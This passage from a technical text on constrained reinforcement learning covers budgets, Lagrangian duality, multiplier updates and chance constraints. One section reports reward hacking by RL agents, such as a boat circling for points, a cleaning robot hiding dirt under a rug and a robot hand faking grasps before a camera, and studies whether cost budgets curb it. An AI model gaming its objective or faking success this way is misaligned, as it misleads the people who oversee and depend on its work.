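The theorem concerns discounted totals, but it also applies to the episodic model after a change of variables. The new state (h, s) includes the step number h, and after step H the episode moves to an end state where reward and cost are zero. For any discount factor β below 1, multiplying the reward and cost at step h by β^−(h−1) cancels the discounting, so the discounted totals equal the original undiscounted ones. For β = 0.999 and the race car's 600 steps, this multiplier never exceeds 1.83, so bounded rewards and costs stay bounded.

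The step number takes only whole values, so the continuity conditions hold in the enlarged model if they hold for each P_h, r_h and c_h. A stationary policy in the enlarged model corresponds to a policy in the original model that can depend on the step. An episodic problem with at least one feasible policy therefore has a best one if the set of actions is compact, the rewards and costs are bounded, and the conditions in either column hold at every step.

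Piunovskiy and Zhang reach the same conclusion without discounting. They minimise non-negative costs in processes that may end in an absorbing, cost-free "cemetery" state. An episodic problem with rewards of at most R_max fits their model if each step has cost R_max − r_h. The total cost is then H·R_max minus the total reward, so minimising the cost maximises the reward.

### Why randomising can be necessary

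The existence theorem does not guarantee a deterministic optimal policy, because in some problems only a randomized policy is optimal. For example, an episode has one step and one state, and the budget is 0.5. The action "go" has reward 1 and cost 1, and the action "stay" has reward 0 and cost 0. The only deterministic policies are to go, which exceeds the budget, and to stay, which has a return of 0. Choosing each action with probability 0.5 gives an expected cost of 0.5 and an expected return of 0.5, the highest of any feasible policy.

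The best policy can still need to randomize when actions are continuous. Suppose the edge of the cart's track is moved from 1 to 0.5, the slip is restored, and the budget is raised to 0.5. Any fixed first move longer than 0.5 now crosses the edge more than half the time, so the best deterministic policy moves 0.5 and then 1, for a return of 1.5. A randomized policy can raise the return to about 1.65 with an expected cost of 0.5. With probability 0.456 it makes a full first move of 1, which almost certainly crosses the edge, and otherwise it aims for 0.36, which crosses about 8 per cent of the time. Once a crossing is practically certain, a longer move adds reward without adding cost, so the best policy accepts a near-certain crossing in some episodes and keeps the risk fairly low in the rest.

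Both solutions mix two deterministic policies, and with a single budget two are always enough when the conditions for existence hold. Each policy can be plotted as a point, with expected cost on the horizontal axis and expected return on the vertical axis. Mixing policies averages their occupancy measures, and therefore their expected costs and returns, so the attainable points form a convex set. The best feasible point lies on the boundary of this set. Piunovskiy and Zhang prove that an occupancy measure is *extreme*, meaning it is not a mixture of two different ones, exactly when a deterministic policy generates it. Any boundary point of a compact convex set in the plane lies on a segment between two extreme points, so two deterministic policies are enough to produce it. With J budgets, the points lie in J + 1 dimensions, and the same argument gives a mixture of at most J + 1 deterministic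 policies.

An agent can carry out such a mixture by drawing one of the deterministic policies at the start of the episode and following it to the end. It can also choose at every step among those policies' actions, with probabilities that depend on the current state. Feinberg and colleagues call a policy of the second kind *chattering* and prove that an optimal one with J + 1 components exists. In the tyre example, the chattering policy picks a side at random at step 1 and then follows the policy that leads to that side. In *On Occupation Measures for Total-Reward MDPs*, Denardo, Feinberg and Rothblum instead start from a randomised policy and study when its occupancy measure can be split into those of simpler policies.

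A component of the mixture can exceed the budget on its own. "Go" costs twice the budget, and the cart's full move costs almost twice its budget. An engineer who tests the mixture by running only one component will therefore measure the wrong cost.

Some engineers object to any randomising, and Rozada and colleagues describe random actions as often prohibitive in safety-critical settings. But in finite problems, requiring a deterministic policy can reduce the return, as the go-or-stay example shows. Finding the best deterministic policy is also NP-complete, so no known algorithm solves every large case in a reasonable time. With this requirement, the problem is no longer a linear programme, because averaging the occupancy measures of two deterministic policies usually gives one that no deterministic policy produces.

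### When the state can replace the coin

Suppose the go-or-stay episode starts at a point s drawn uniformly from the interval from 0 to 1, and everything else is unchanged. The rule "go if s is below 0.5" goes in half of all episodes, so its expected return and cost are both 0.5, the same as with the coin. The rule achieves this without randomising, because the starting point is already random.

This works because the starting distribution is *atomless*, meaning that no single state has positive probability, so the agent can divide the states into groups of any probability it needs. It can also match several totals at once. For example, if going earned 2s instead of 1, the coin flip would still earn 0.5 on average at a cost of 0.5, and so would the deterministic rule "go if s is between 0.25 and 0.75".

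For a single step, this follows from Lyapunov's convexity theorem, which states that the values of an atomless vector-valued measure form a convex and compact set. With a fixed horizon, we start from a best randomised policy and replace its rules one step at a time. We first keep the rules for steps 2 to H, which determine the expected future return and cost for each starting state and first action. The one-step result then gives a deterministic rule for step 1 that keeps the averages of both the same. If the kernels are atomless too, the state at step 2 also has an atomless distribution, so we can replace the rule there in the same way. After H replacements, the policy is deterministic and has the same return and cost as the original.

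Feinberg and Piunovskiy prove general versions in two papers. *Nonatomic total rewards Markov decision processes with multiple criteria* (2002) shows that deterministic policies that may depend on the step can achieve every combination of expected totals that any policy can, provided only that the starting distribution and the kernels are atomless. This is enough for an episodic problem. *Sufficiency of Deterministic Policies for Atomless Discounted and Uniformly Absorbing MDPs* (2018) proves the harder result that each of these combinations can be achieved by a deterministic policy that uses the same rule at every step. The theorem covers discounted problems with bounded rewards and "uniformly absorbing" problems, in which the expected time remaining after step n goes to zero uniformly over all policies. Episodes of H steps are uniformly absorbing because every policy stops after H steps.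 The definition of atomless excludes the end state.

The two equivalences hold without continuous kernels or rewards, but they don't guarantee that an optimal policy exists. Feinberg and colleagues combine the 2018 theorem with their own existence theorem to show that atomless discounted problems have a deterministic optimal policy, under slightly stronger bounds on the rewards.

Rozada and colleagues regard the atomless assumption as mild, because random disturbances are common in physical systems. Gaussian noise in every coordinate makes the kernels atomless, but the starting distribution must be atomless too. The cart always starts at exactly 0, so the theorem does not apply to it, and with the edge at 0.5 its best policy must randomize. A wall that sometimes brings a car to a complete stop also breaks the assumption.

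Even where the theorem applies, the deterministic policy may be impractical. If the cart's start varied evenly between −0.001 and 0.001, the rule "move 1 if s is below −0.000088, otherwise aim for 0.36" would achieve almost the same return and cost as the mixture. But it would need a sensor accurate to less than a ten-thousandth of a unit, and a function that jumps from 1 to 0.36 at a single point. A learning program that fits smooth functions would probably blur the jump, which could raise the cost or lower the return. The theorem guarantees that a deterministic rule exists, but not that it is continuous or robust to measurement error, so the random mixture may be safer.

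### Dependence on the starting distribution

With a budget, the best policy depends on how often each starting state occurs, because the programme contains μ. Without one, dynamic programming finds a policy that is best from every starting state, so these frequencies do not matter. For example, suppose the agent goes if s is below 0.5 and earns a reward of 1 for going. If the starting states are spread evenly over the whole interval, the expected cost equals the budget of 0.5. If every episode starts below 0.5, the agent always goes and the cost is twice the budget. If every episode starts above 0.5, the agent never goes and misses a return of 0.5 that the budget would have allowed.

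An engineer who tunes a car's policy for one set of starting positions therefore cannot assume that it will stay within the budget, or remain the best, when the car starts from others. The policy could exceed the budget even if the flow equations are correct.

Even when μ is exactly right, the budget limits only the average over starts. The rule above incurs a cost of 1, twice the budget, from any s below 0.5, and no cost from any other start. If different starts correspond to different people, such as patients arriving in different conditions, the average does not show that some of them bear all the risk.

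The obvious remedy is to require V₁^c(s) ≤ d for every starting state s. This changes both the return and the form of the best policy. With a reward of 2s for going, the best policy under the average budget goes whenever s is above 0.5 and earns 0.75. Under a budget for each starting state, the agent can go with probability at most one half from any state, so it earns at most 0.5. The best policy must also randomize again, because a deterministic policy exceeds the budget at every state where it goes. The results on atomless problems do not apply, since they cover a finite number of expected totals and this requirement imposes a constraint for each of infinitely many states.

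### Keeping track of the cost already spent

The Derman–Strauch lemma implies that an agent can ignore what it has already spent without reducing its best expected return, but its spending can still vary from one episode to the next. Suppose an episode begins on a rough or a smooth patch of ground with equal probability, and the rough patch costs 1 while the smooth patch costs nothing. Both patches lead to the same state at step 2, where the agent can stay or go, and going earns a reward of 1 at a cost of 1. The budget is 1, of which the starting patch uses 0.5 on average.

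An agent that looks only at its current state does best by flipping a coin at step 2. An agent that remembers its spending can instead go exactly when the start was smooth. Both have an expected return of 0.5 and an expected cost of 1, and their occupancy measures are identical. The totals in single episodes differ:

| Total cost of an episode | Coin flip | Go only after a smooth start |
|---|---|---|
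| 0 | 1 in 4 | never |
| 1 | 1 in 2 | always |
| 2 | 1 in 4 | never |

The occupancy measure records how often each state-action pair occurs at each step, but not which pairs occur together in one episode. It therefore determines the average total cost but not the spread around that average. If the engineer required that no episode cost more than 1, the agent without a memory would have to stay every time and earn nothing, while the agent that tracks its accumulated cost would still earn 0.5.

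Adding the accumulated cost to the state gives the agent this memory, and a policy can then depend on it as it does on the rest of the state. If costs can take any value in a range, this adds one more continuous coordinate to the state, which gives the learner more to explore.

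## Why set a budget instead of subtracting a penalty from the reward?

Computing the best policy with a linear programme requires the transition kernel, which an online learner does not know. Many engineers instead drop the constraint and subtract a multiple of the cost from the reward. The agent then earns r_h − λc_h at each step, for some fixed weight λ ≥ 0, and any algorithm for ordinary Markov decision processes can train it. This penalty is not a reliable substitute for a budget, because the engineer may be unable to find the right weight, and even the right weight may not lead to the right policy.

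### The Lagrangian

The *Lagrangian* connects the two problems. It takes the expected return of a policy π and subtracts the weighted amount by which the expected cost exceeds the budget:

L(π, λ) = E[r₁ + … + r_H] − λ (E[c₁ + … + c_H] − d)

The weight λ is the *multiplier*. Since λd is the same for every policy, a policy that maximises L also maximises the penalised reward.

Let D(λ) be the largest value of L that any policy attains at weight λ. A feasible policy has a cost of at most d, so its L is at least its return. D(λ) is therefore an upper bound on the best feasible return, whatever the weight. For the cart with its edge at 1 and noise of 0.1, the bound is 2 at λ = 0, 1.836 at λ = 0.97 and 1.855 at λ = 2. The bound is lowest at a weight of about 0.97, where it equals the cart's best return within the budget. That weight is also the rate at which the best return rises with the budget,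 so an extra 0.001 of budget would raise the best return by about 0.00097.

### Why the duality gap is zero

The difference between the lowest bound and the best feasible return is the *duality gap*. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (Paternain, Chamon and colleagues, 2019) proved that this gap is zero for discounted problems with compact state and action spaces and bounded rewards. The proof requires that some policy be *strictly feasible*, meaning that it meets every constraint by some margin.

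This problem is not convex in the policy, as the two routes round the tyre showed, and nonconvex problems often have a gap. The proof therefore uses the best return P(d) as a function of the budget d. If a fair coin toss at the start of each episode chooses between the best policies for budgets of 0.2 and 0.6, the expected cost is at most 0.4 and the expected return is the average of P(0.2) and P(0.6). Some ordinary policy has the same occupancy measure as this mixture, so P(0.4) is at least that average. P is therefore concave. At any budget for which some policy has an expected cost strictly below the budget, a straight line touches the curve and lies nowhere below it, and the slope of this line is the right multiplier. The same argument works for a fixed horizon with bounded rewards and costs. For finite problems, *Finite-Time Guarantees for Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Partial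 Observability* (2026) derives the result directly from linear programming duality.

Without a strictly feasible policy, there may be no finite multiplier. Suppose an agent chooses a number a between 0 and 1, earns a, incurs a cost of a², and has a budget of 0. Only a = 0 is feasible. But for any weight λ of at least one half, the action that maximises the penalised reward is 1/(2λ), which is above 0. The curve P(d) = √d is vertical at d = 0, so no line of finite slope is tangent to it there.

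A baseline policy with safety margin ξ rules this out and also limits the multiplier. At the right weight λ*, the baseline's L is its return plus λ*ξ, which cannot exceed the best feasible return. Hence

λ* ≤ (best feasible return − baseline return) / ξ

If the cart stays put and then moves 1, it earns a reward of 1 with a margin of almost 0.05, so λ* is at most about 17. The true value is 0.97, but the bound gives an algorithm a finite range to search.

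If the agent is restricted to deterministic policies, there can be a gap between the best feasible return and the lowest bound. In the go-or-stay problem with a budget of 0.5, the best feasible deterministic policy earns 0, while the lowest bound is 0.5. Rozada and colleagues prove that the gap is zero again if the starting distribution and the kernels are atomless. Their proof uses the fact that the set of attainable pairs of return and cost is convex in atomless models, even without randomising.

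Paternain and colleagues show that with a policy class such as a neural network, the remaining gap can be made as small as desired if the class can approximate any policy closely enough. But the error grows with the time scale. If the action probabilities are off by ε in every state, the discounted occupancy measure can be off by ε/(1 − γ), or 100ε when γ = 0.99. An unknown kernel is harder to deal with. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) shows that a gap can appear when the constraint must hold for every kernel in a set. The averaging argument fails there because the policy that reproduces a mixture under one kernel generally does not reproduce it under another.

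### The right weight depends on the dynamics

Even with a zero gap, an engineer still has to find λ*. At the cart's best penalised first move, moving slightly further must gain as much reward as it adds in penalty. If the noise has standard deviation σ and φ is the standard normal density, this means

1 = λ φ(z) / σ, where z = (1 − a₁) / σ

The budget of 0.05 requires z = 1.645, where φ(z) is about 0.103, so the right multiplier is σ/0.103, or 0.97 for σ = 0.1. It is proportional to the noise, so an engineer who doesn't know how much the cart slips can't calculate it. The table shows what happens if the multiplier stays at 0.97 on other tracks.

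| Noise σ | Right multiplier | Longest first move within budget | First move with λ = 0.97 | Probability of passing the edge with λ = 0.97 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.48 | 0.918 | 0.899 | 0.02 |
| 0.1 | 0.97 | 0.836 | 0.836 | 0.05 |
| 0.2 | 1.94 | 0.671 | 0.770 | 0.125 |

The penalised cart passes the edge two and a half times as often as the budget allows on the slippery track, and is more cautious than necessary on the firmer one. With a budget, the engineer states the acceptable probability once, and the dynamics determine the penalty weight.

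In larger problems there is no formula for the weight, so engineers search by trial and error. Paternain and colleagues argue that tuning the weights can be as hard as the learning problem itself, because a weight has no simple relation to the cost of the policy it produces. *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tried eight fixed weights from 0.3 to 1,000 in several simulated tasks to find the largest that kept at least three quarters of the unpenalised return. In a task where a simulated car drives to a goal, even the smallest weight kept less than that.

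Even if an algorithm chooses the penalty weight, the engineer still has to set the weight's upper limit. *Online Optimization for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025), whose method trains on recorded data, compared limits of 2, 5 and 10. In one simulated drone task, the cost was over 13 times the threshold with a limit of 2, but about a quarter of the threshold with a limit of 5. In tasks where costs were already low, a high limit could reduce the reward.

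### The right weight may not give the right policy

In the go-or-stay problem, the right multiplier is 1. With that multiplier, going earns 1 and loses 1 to the penalty, while staying earns and loses nothing, so every mixture of the two is equally good. The penalised problem therefore gives the agent no reason to go exactly half the time.

*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain et al., 2021) describes a monitoring problem with the same defect. A robot moves between a base R₀ and two regions, R₁ and R₂. From the base it must go to one of the regions, and from a region it can stay or return to the base. In the long run it must spend at least a third of its time in each region, and otherwise as much time as possible at the base. Choosing between the two available moves with equal probability solves the problem, since the robot then spends a third of its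 time in each of the three places.

A penalised version gives a reward of 1 for each step at the base, λ₁ for each step in R₁ and λ₂ for each step in R₂. Rewarding time in the regions this way is equivalent to penalising a shortfall.

| Weights | Best penalised policies | Do they meet the requirement? |
|---|---|---|
| both below 1 | return to the base every second step | no, the regions share half the time and need two thirds |
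| λ₁ at least 1 and above λ₂ | avoid R₂ | no |
| λ₂ at least 1 and above λ₁ | avoid R₁ | no |
| equal and above 1 | settle in one region for good | only on average, if the robot picks the region at random, and it never returns to the base |
| both exactly 1 | all policies | some do, but all earn the same |

No choice of weights singles out a policy that meets the requirement. The only weights compatible with the best policy are λ₁ = λ₂ = 1, and under them it scores no higher than staying in R₁ for ever. The duality gap is still zero, as *Learning Weakly Communicating Average-Reward CMDPs* (2026) proves for finite long-run problems in which the agent can travel between all states, except any that every policy eventually leaves for good. The best penalised *value* is therefore correct, but it does not identify the policy.

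Calvo-Fullana and colleagues expect such ties to be common, because whenever the best feasible policy has to randomise, at least two policies must tie at the right weight. The cart with its edge at 1 has no such tie. At λ = 0.97 only one first move is best, and it is also the best feasible first move.

### How the multiplier update works

An algorithm can adjust the weight from measured costs without knowing the kernel. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the standard rule in terms of cost and budget. In episode k, the algorithm

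1. finds a policy that maximises the penalised reward r_h − λ_k c_h;
2. runs the policy and measures its cost C_k;
3. sets λ_{k+1} = max(0, λ_k + η(C_k − d)), where η is a step size.

The weight rises after an episode over budget and falls after one under budget. If C_k is the policy's expected cost, the slope of D at λ_k is d − C_k, so each update is a step downhill on D. D is convex because it is the maximum of many straight lines, so any local minimum is also the global minimum.

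On the cart with its edge at 1, the weight settles near 0.97 if the steps are small. With the edge at 0.5 and a budget of 0.5, it never settles. The right weight there is about 0.70, where a full first move of 1 and a short one of 0.36 are equally good. With η = 0.1, a starting weight of λ = 0 and expected costs, the cart makes the full move for 14 episodes, passing the edge almost every time, while λ climbs by 0.05 per episode to 0.70. It then makes the short move, which has an expected cost of about 0.08, so λ falls by 0.042 to about 0.66. The cart returns to the full move, λ rises to 0.71, and the switching continues. In the long run the cart makes the full move in about 46 per cent of episodes, as the best randomised policy does. The average cost is on budget, although each policy the cart uses is far over or far under it.

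Calvo-Fullana and colleagues prove a general version of this. If some policy is strictly feasible, the rewards are bounded and the measurements are unbiased, then the long-run averages meet the constraints with probability one, and the average return falls short of the best by at most an amount proportional to η. The theorem doesn't cover the policy in use when learning stops. If an engineer switched off the cart's learning after a given episode, the cart would make only the full move or only the short one from then on.

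Most practical programs use *primal-dual* methods, which improve the policy by one small step before each multiplier update instead of solving the penalised problem afresh. This adds a delay. In one run of the monitoring problem by Calvo-Fullana and colleagues, the weight on R₁ passed 1 after about 382,000 rollouts, but the policy did not switch until about 390,000. The weight kept growing in the meantime, which made the swings larger.

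*Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020) compares the Lagrange multiplier update to an integral controller, which reacts only to the accumulated error. It adds terms for the current violation and its rate of change, which damps the oscillations. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) says that both the classical and the damped update still cause oscillations and frequent violations, and proposes a different controller.

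### Carrying the multiplier in the state

According to *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* (Lu, Lin and colleagues, 2026), storing all the policies from training and drawing one at random for each episode takes a lot of memory, and any single stored policy may violate the constraints badly.

Calvo-Fullana and colleagues keep the switching but need only one policy. They add the multiplier λ to the state and train a policy π(s, λ) to maximise the penalised reward for every λ in a range. After training, the update rule keeps changing λ, and the policy's behaviour changes with it. In the monitoring problem, the multiplier for a region tracks how far the robot has fallen behind on its visits there. Once the shortfall is large enough, the robot goes to that region and stays until it has caught up.

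One test used a continuous 10 × 10 square with four regions, where the agent had to spend at least 20, 15, 10 and 5 per cent of its time. All 100 runs of 200,000 steps met all four requirements. For a task that runs without a break, meeting requirements on average over time is often what the engineer wants. In an episodic task, the multiplier has to carry over from one episode to the next, and the cart would still alternate between full and short moves. Its average cost would meet the budget even though its policy would exceed the budget in nearly half the episodes.

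### Regularisation

Another remedy changes the problem slightly so that it has a single solution and the updates can settle there. *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes part of the instability to the minimisation of the Lagrangian L over the multiplier λ. For a fixed policy, L is linear in λ, so the minimising λ jumps from zero to its upper limit as the cost C passes the budget d, even if the algorithm knows the cost exactly. Adding τλ²/2 to L, with a small τ, makes the minimising λ change continuously with C, and between those limits it equals (C − d)/τ.

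D-PGPD, the deterministic policy gradient primal-dual method of Rozada and colleagues, regularises both sides. It adds τλ²/2 to the Lagrangian and subtracts τ‖a‖²/2 from the reward at each step, which discourages large actions. In each iteration, it moves the action in every state towards higher penalised value, with a quadratic charge for moving far from the previous action. At the same time it updates the multiplier to

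λ_{t+1} = (1 − ητ)λ_t + η(C_t − d)

and clips the result to the range from 0 to an upper limit based on ξ. The factor 1 − ητ pulls the weight back a little each time and so damps the swings.

Suppose an agent chooses an action a between 0 and 1, receives a reward of a, and incurs a cost of a, with a budget of 0.5. Without regularisation, the best action jumps from 1 to 0 as the penalty weight λ passes 1. With regularisation strength τ = 0.01, the problem has a single solution at a ≈ 0.51. This action is stable but slightly over budget, so the engineer would have to tighten the budget to compensate.

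The convergence proof for D-PGPD assumes that a strictly feasible deterministic policy exists. The model must also be atomless for the zero-gap theorem to apply. The action values, meaning the expected totals after taking a given action and then following the policy, must be Lipschitz in the action, so they change at most in proportion to the change in action. The penalised action value must also be concave in the action, if necessary after subtracting a quadratic term smaller than the regulariser. Linear dynamics with concave rewards and utilities satisfy this last condition.

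For the cart with its edge at 0.5, the penalised value is not concave. It has one peak at 0.36 and another at 1, with a dip between them. Removing the dip at λ = 0.7 would take a penalty of about 8.5a². The largest reward for a move is 1, so the solution would then bear little relation to the original problem. The cart's policies swing so far because the peaks are separate, which concavity rules out. When the penalised value is concave, tied actions form an unbroken range, and regularisation can select one in the middle.

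If the action values are already concave, the final policy's return is within ε of the best and it violates the constraint by at most ε after a number of iterations of order ε⁻⁶, up to logarithmic factors. The version that learns from samples needs a simulator and on the order of ε⁻¹⁸ simulated runs, which is 10¹⁸ times a constant for ε = 0.1. Rozada and colleagues acknowledge room for improvement. Their tests needed far less. In a navigation task with a speed limit, the oscillations died out over 40,000 iterations and the final policy satisfied the constraint. A standard dual method reached a similar average return but varied widely and violated the constraint.

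Lu and colleagues regularise with an entropy bonus, which rewards a policy for spreading probability over several actions. With this bonus, each weight has a unique best policy. That policy is randomised, so it could put probability near both of the cart's peaks. Their final policy comes within ε after about ε⁻³·⁵ policy-gradient evaluations, but their proof covers discounted problems with finite states and actions, and an extension to policies built on linear features. Their comparison of earlier methods includes only one guarantee for a fixed horizon, which requires about ε⁻¹⁰ evaluations.

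### Does a separate cost prevent reward hacking?

*Reward hacking* is behaviour that scores highly on the stated reward but defeats its purpose. Wendl and colleagues argue that separating cost from reward prevents agents from achieving high performance through harmful behaviour. This can be only partly true because, by the duality theorem, the best feasible policy also maximises r − λ*c. An agent could therefore learn the same behaviour, good or bad, from a single combined reward.

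The budget does prevent the agent from trading harm for reward at a rate that nobody intended. Suppose an engineer multiplies the cart's reward by 10 and leaves the penalty at 0.97. The extra reward outweighs the penalty at every distance, so the cart makes a full first move and passes the edge half the time. With the budget, the best first move is still 0.836, because rescaling the reward does not change which policies are feasible. Likewise, if there is an unexpected source of reward, the agent may not exceed the budget to get it, however much it could earn there.

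A budget doesn't prevent exploits that incur no cost. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent playing the boat-racing game CoastRunners that circles in a lagoon, hitting the same three targets as they reappear. It scores about 20 per cent more than human players and never finishes the race. A cost on collisions could stop it from crashing into other boats, but circling without crashing would still be feasible. The paper also describes agents in the strategy game StarCraft II that earned reward for damaging enemy shields, and so let the shields regenerate in order to damage them again. A safety budget wouldn't help there, because the fault is in the reward.

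An engineer who already knows about an exploit can define a cost for it. Osei (2026), in *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*, trained a simulated robot in a room with four pieces of dirt. The reward came from a sensor that counted clean-looking cells, so covering dirt with a rug earned as much reward as removing it. The robot covered two pieces and delivered none to the bin. Osei then added a cost of 1 for each piece covered and for any piece still in the robot's grip at the end. A second robot, trained with this cost, covered nothing and delivered two pieces.

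The cost works so well here because it measures the deception exactly. In every episode,

gain on the sensor = pieces delivered + cost

A budget of d on the expected cost would therefore guarantee that expected deliveries fall short of the expected sensor gain by at most d. Osei used a fixed penalty of 2 instead of a budget, and a single room layout. The cost alone may not explain the second robot's improvement, because that robot also had longer training and demonstrations of honest cleaning. In an earlier version, where the program overwrote those demonstrations, its performance fell back towards the first robot's. The exploits also did not disappear entirely. The final run had a cost of 1 with nothing covered, which means the robot ended it holding a piece it had not delivered.

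The identity holds only if the list of exploits is complete. If the robot could also push dirt behind a cupboard, and the cost function did not count this, the robot would score higher on the sensor without using any of its budget. According to *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026), earlier theoretical work showed that preventing reward hacking requires restricting the available policies or controlling the optimisation. A budget restricts the policies, but only according to what the cost function counts.

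Measurements of the cost can also be wrong. Dharna and colleagues recount how a simulated robot hand, trained on human judgements of video clips, learned to hover between the camera and an object so that it only seemed to grasp the object. A cost for failed grasps would have had the same flaw if it were judged from the same camera. Even accurate measurements do not help if the cost function omits something that matters, such as the cart's final position.

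## Is a budget on expected cost the right description of safety?

Even with a complete and accurate cost function, the engineer still has to choose whether to limit the total cost or the cost at each step, and whether the limit must hold on average or in every episode. A budget on expected cost limits the average total. Wachi and colleagues compare it with six other formulations from papers on safe reinforcement learning, and the choice of formulation can change which policies count as safe.

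### Harm that adds up over a run

Some harms matter only in total. *Provably Efficient RL under Episode-Wise Safety in Constrained MDPs* gives the example of a drone, which may draw a lot of power for a moment but must not empty its battery. Suppose the battery holds 100 units, a flight lasts 100 steps, and each step uses 0.5 units if the drone hovers or 5 if it climbs. A limit of 1 unit per step would protect the battery but prevent the drone from ever climbing, even though a flight with 4 steps of climbing and 96 of hovering uses only 68 units.

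Chow, Nachum and colleagues (2018), in *A Lyapunov-based Approach to Safe Reinforcement Learning*, argue that in robot motion planning, resource allocation and finance it is more natural to define safety over a whole trajectory than over particular states and actions. They note that some algorithms replace the budget with a stricter limit at each step, which is easier to handle but makes the resulting policies too conservative.

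A budget also covers many requirements with one formula. The same learning algorithm works whether the cost is energy, wear, pollution or the number of visits to undesirable states. Wachi and colleagues say budgets are popular partly because expected cost has the same structure as expected return. The value functions, linear programmes and multipliers of the earlier sections all rely on this shared structure.

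The drone example, however, supports a limit on each flight's total rather than on the average across flights. If half of all flights need 60 units and the other half need 140, the average is 100, so the policy meets a budget of 100 even though half the flights run out of power in the air.

### The same average, a different risk

Suppose policy A has a cost of 1 in every episode, while policy B has a cost of 100 in one episode out of a hundred and no cost in the others.

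| | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Expected cost | 1 | 1 |
| Chance that an episode costs more than 10 | 0 | 1 in 100 |
| Average cost of the worst 5 per cent of episodes | 1 | 20 |
| Chance that 50 test episodes show no cost at all | 0 | about 60 per cent |

Every budget allows both policies or neither, and every penalty weight λ penalizes them equally. The last row also shows that an engineer who tests policy B for 50 episodes will more often than not conclude that it is harmless.

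The difference matters if safety in one episode cannot make up for harm in another. A company that pays for repairs to a large fleet may not mind the difference, because over 10,000 independent episodes policy A costs 10,000 and policy B costs 10,000 give or take about 1,000. But if the cost is injury to a passenger, the safe journeys of other passengers do not compensate for it.

An engineer who considers a cost of 100 more than a hundred times as bad as a cost of 1 can put that judgement into the cost function. Squaring the costs, for example, leaves policy A's average at 1 and raises policy B's to 100. This works if the harm happens in a single step, like a crash. If the harm builds up over many steps, like heat damage to a motor, the engineer has to square the episode's total, which a cost function that depends only on the current state and action cannot do.

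### Limits at each step

A limit at every step prevents low costs at one step from offsetting high costs at another. *Instance-Dependent Regret for CMDPs with Step-Wise Constraints* (Zuo, Stradi and colleagues, 2026) measures violation by summing the amounts by which the cost at each step exceeds a threshold τ. Costs of 0.9 and 0.1 at two steps meet a total budget of 1, but with τ = 0.5 they count as a violation of 0.4.

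Their threshold applies to the *mean* cost of an action, so it still averages over random outcomes. Suppose an action causes a crash with probability 0.3, and a crash costs 1. The mean cost is 0.3, below the threshold, so the agent may take the action at every step. If the crashes are independent, an episode with ten such actions has a 97 per cent chance of at least one crash.

*A Near-Optimal Algorithm for Safe Reinforcement Learning Under Instantaneous Hard Constraints* (Shi, Liang and Shroff, 2023) adopts a stricter rule. The cost depends on the state, the action and the next state, and it must stay below the limit for every next state that has positive probability. The paper also allows for unsafe states, from which no action can meet the limit with certainty. For example, a car heading for a tyre at full speed may not have broken any rule yet, but it can no longer avoid the collision.

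The agent therefore has to plan ahead. We can find the safe states and actions by working backwards from the last step of the episode. At that step, a state is safe if it has an action that meets the limit. At each earlier step, an action is safe if it meets the limit and leads only to safe states, and a state is safe if it has at least one safe action. Shi and colleagues call the network of safe states and actions a *safe subgraph*.

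Both kinds of step-wise limit can be written as budgets. The strict kind is, as before, a budget of 0 on the number of steps that break the limit. The weaker kind requires only that the *expected* cost at each step h stay below a threshold, and it becomes H budgets, each covering one step. The race car would need 600 budgets, and its best policy might mix as many as 601 deterministic policies.

### The chance of ever being unsafe

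An engineer may instead want to bound the probability that an episode contains any unsafe step. Control theorists call this a *joint chance constraint*. If each unsafe step costs 1, the total cost is the number N of unsafe steps, and Markov's inequality gives

P(N ≥ 1) ≤ E[N] ≤ d

A budget of 0.05 therefore keeps the chance of any unsafe step at or below 5 per cent. When d is 1 or more, the inequality guarantees nothing, because no probability exceeds 1. The same problem arises if the engineer allows a 1 per cent chance of being unsafe at each step of a 600-step episode, because the expected number of unsafe steps is then 6. If the steps were independent, only about one episode in 400 would have no unsafe steps.

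Where the inequality does apply, it can give a much stricter budget than necessary. Suppose a car that leaves the arena spends 60 steps outside on average. To guarantee at most a 1 per cent chance of leaving, the engineer would set the budget at 0.01, which would let the car leave in only one episode in 6,000.

Schmid, Fochesato and colleagues (2023), in *Computing Optimal Joint Chance Constrained Control Policies*, avoid this loss by adding a flag b to the state. For a safe set G, the flag starts at 1 if the first state is in G, and then

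b_{h+1} = b_h if s_{h+1} is in G, and 0 otherwise

The flag drops to 0 at the first unsafe state and stays there, so its expected final value is exactly the probability that the whole episode is safe. It serves the same purpose as the earlier marker for the first unsafe step, and the budget is again the permitted probability δ.

*Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that a cumulative budget can imply a probabilistic constraint if the cost function is suitable, but the two formulations are not equivalent. Adding the flag to the state makes them equivalent. Schmid and colleagues prove that, for continuous states and actions, an optimal policy can be a mixture of two deterministic policies that depend on the step, the state and the flag. They assume that the action set is compact and the kernel and running costs vary continuously with the action. To find the mixture,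 they solve the penalised problem by dynamic programming and adjust the multiplier by bisection, which repeatedly halves the range containing the right value.

The flag can also produce behaviour the engineer did not want. Once a car has touched one tyre, hitting the other two uses no more of the budget. Schmid and colleagues call such policies "controversial", because when every safe action scores poorly on the objective, the best policy may choose actions likely to break the constraint. *Joint Chance Constrained Safe-Optimal Control* (2026) changes the objective so that a policy gains nothing by becoming unsafe. However, the new problem is not Markov, and it is unclear whether extending the state would make it Markov. A simpler precaution is to use two budgets, one for the first unsafe step and one for the number of unsafe steps.

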